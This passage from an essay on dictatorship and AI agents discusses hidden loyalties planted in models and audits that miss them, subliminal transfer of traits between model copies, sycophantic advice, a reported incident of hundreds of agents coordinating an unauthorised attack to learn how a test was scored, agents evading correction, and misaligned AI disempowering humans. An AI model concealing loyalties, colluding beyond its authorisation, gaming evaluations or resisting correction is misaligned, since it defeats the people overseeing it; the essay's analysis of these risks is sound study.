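The result is fairly encouraging for a ruler who has the training data, full access to the model and several independent teams of experts, but less so for one who has dismissed his experts or who buys a finished system from a supplier who keeps the data secret. A hostile supplier could also try harder than Marks and colleagues did to defeat an audit.

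*AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, is a larger test with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties to particular countries, and does not disclose it when asked directly. The researchers built an automated investigator, and its success varied greatly with how they had trained the behaviour into the model. It caught models trained on written documents more easily than models trained on demonstrations, and extra training against detection made the behaviours harder to find. Someone planting a loyalty could therefore choose the training method that makes it hardest for auditors to find.

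### Copies with the same fault

Majority voting protects a ruler against errors that advisers make independently. If nine advisers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong, the majority will be wrong less than once in a thousand decisions. But if the nine are copies that make the same errors, the majority will still be wrong 10 per cent of the time.

Finnveden and colleagues propose voting as a remedy only for random changes in values, and they would give the voters slightly different backgrounds. They note a similar limit on error correction in computers, where storing several copies of data protects it from small random faults but not from a meteor that destroys the computer holding all the copies.

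According to Egorov and Sonin, a council of human advisers protects a ruler in two ways. Advisers with independent information know more together than any one of them alone. They also find it hard to coordinate a betrayal, because one adviser's lie fails unless the other has also noticed the danger and lies too. Each therefore demands a larger reward for betraying the ruler, which lets him appoint more competent people to a council than he would to a single post.

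Identical AI copies that read the same reports would provide neither form of protection. The second copy would add no information, and a copy considering a lie could predict the other's decision from its own. Giving them different reports would help with the lack of information, but each could still predict the other's decision. Agents from separate developers would help with both problems, though the ruler would then depend on more suppliers.

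Agents that descend from the same model can share a fault even after separate training. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave one model a preference for owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. A copy of the original model, trained on those lists, also began to prefer owls. The preference did not pass between models with different origins. If a loyalty can spread in the same way, an engineer could read every line of the training data without noticing it.

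### Advice the ruler cannot judge

In Egorov and Sonin's model, whoever wins a power struggle always learns afterwards what the adviser had really seen. A ruler whose agents are much more capable than he is may never learn this. Suppose an agent advises him to replace the guards at the airport, and no coup follows. He would see the same thing whether the agent had prevented a coup, there had never been a plot, or the new guards were part of a plot not yet carried out.

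Egorov and Sonin argue that a dictator who relies on an adviser's private information shares power with that adviser, who holds real authority while the dictator keeps formal authority. By this reasoning, a ruler who cannot evaluate his AI agents' advice has given up part of his power to them or to whoever shaped them. Davidson and colleagues warn that secretly loyal AI systems could give misleading technical and strategic advice to their master's opponents while helping him fully.

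Even honest agents might leave a dictator misinformed. An AI system has no career or family to protect, so it should have less reason than a minister to hide bad news. But developers train these systems by rewarding some answers over others, and a ruler who rewards agreement will get agents that agree with him. The model that Marks and colleagues built had learned a similar habit: it tried to give whatever answers would be scored highly.

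A ruler could avoid some of these dangers by using weaker systems whose work he can check. Like a ruler who chooses a deputy such as Molotov, he would be accepting worse advice for the sake of safety. Atatürk's solution, being as able as his deputy, would not be available to a ruler whose agents were far more capable than any human.

### Whether disobedient agents are a faction

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that hundreds of agents that were supposed to be working separately had coordinated an unauthorised attack on an outside company, apparently to find out how their test was being scored. If that was their aim, they were pursuing their task by means their developers did not want, which is closer to a failure of instruction than to factional plotting. Unlike two plotting generals, they would not have been trying to gain power over anyone.

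The ruler can tell whether disobedient agents have misunderstood him or have a conflicting aim by correcting them and seeing what they do. They would stop if they had misunderstood, but if they had a conflicting aim, they would continue in secret or try to prevent him from correcting them again. It would then be reasonable to call them a faction with no human members. If they were secretly obeying a human rival, the faction would be the rival and his allies, with the agents as their troops.

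The coordination should worry a ruler even if the motive was innocent. Dictators have long benefited because plotters struggle to find and trust one another. Agents that can organise themselves by the hundred do not seem to have that difficulty, so a shared aim that conflicts with the ruler's might be all they need to mount a plot.

### Whether AI makes dictators less secure

In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, the legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) argues that autonomous AI will weaken dictatorships. He says authoritarian states rule largely through threats, but courts cannot imprison an AI agent and interrogators cannot frighten it into confessing. An agent can also move across borders or multiply very quickly. These states depend on loyalty to the nation or the party as well, which he thinks an AI agent can only simulate. Automation would leave the regime with more redundant and disaffected citizens.

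The formula for betrayal supports his point about punishment. If a ruler can neither pay nor punish his adviser, then w and π are both zero, and the adviser will lie for any reward. All the methods dictators have used to control able subordinates would be useless, and the ruler's safety would depend entirely on the AI agents not wanting anything a rival could offer.

The point about simulated loyalty is weaker. A dictator needs agents that act loyally in every situation, and whether they feel anything makes no practical difference to him. But he has to worry about agents that act loyally only until they have a chance to succeed against him. Veitch predicts that regimes will find autonomous systems impossible to align, basing this on their unpredictability and indifference to sanctions. He does not consider the testing and resetting described in *AGI and Lock-in*.

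Finnveden and colleagues also address the possibility that alignment fails. If developers keep building more numerous and more capable AI systems without learning to control them, misaligned AI systems may end up ruling the world and permanently disempower humans. On this view, a serious alignment failure could remove a dictator, but it would not return power to his generals and ministers or revive the old struggles among human factions.

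This answer applies to systems that can govern without people. Less capable agents might fail in more ordinary ways, such as failing to act in an unfamiliar crisis or obeying forged orders. The ruler would then need officers and engineers again, and they could resume their old quarrels. These failures seem likely to come first, because a ruler in a hurry would start replacing people before the agents could do all their work.

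### The people still around the ruler

A ruler without ministers would still have relatives, doctors and perhaps a few engineers. If his agents obeyed only him, the people who could speak to him every day would become very powerful. In December 1922 the Soviet leadership made Stalin responsible for keeping the sick Lenin away from political business, which gave Stalin control over Lenin's living conditions. The nurse or son of a ruler served by AI agents might have similar influence, especially if the ruler was too ill to check what the agents did in his name.

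Building an agent that obeys one man is also hard because he may become too ill to give orders. In March 1953 Stalin lay helpless for hours after his stroke because his guards were afraid to enter his room without being called. AI agents that waited for orders from an unconscious ruler would repeat the guards' mistake across the whole government. Agents that kept following his last orders might continue a war he had been about to end.

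Somebody therefore has to decide when the ruler is no longer fit to command. Whoever has that power, whether a doctor or the agents themselves, can use it to depose him. If it is a doctor, anyone who wants power has a reason to bribe or threaten the doctor. Dementia would be harder to deal with than a stroke, because it develops slowly and the ruler may deny it. He might order his agents to ignore a correct diagnosis.

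Death raises the same questions, and the regimes of personal rulers seldom outlive them. Even a ruler who did not age could die in an accident or be assassinated. Finnveden and colleagues describe how AI systems could store huge amounts of data about an institution's founders and use it to predict what they would have thought about new problems. A dictator's agents might then go on governing as he would have wished, without a successor. His heirs would inherit no power unless one of them could change the agents' instructions or the data they used to predict his wishes.

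If the ruler wanted a human successor, he could tell only the agents whom he had chosen, so that the heir had no reason to hurry the ruler's death. But his relatives could not check the agents' announcement. If the agents named his nephew, his daughter could not tell whether the ruler had chosen him, an engineer had altered the record, or the agents had arrived at the name themselves. And if she had persuaded an engineer to make some of the agents loyal to her, the country would again have two rulers with separate AI forces.
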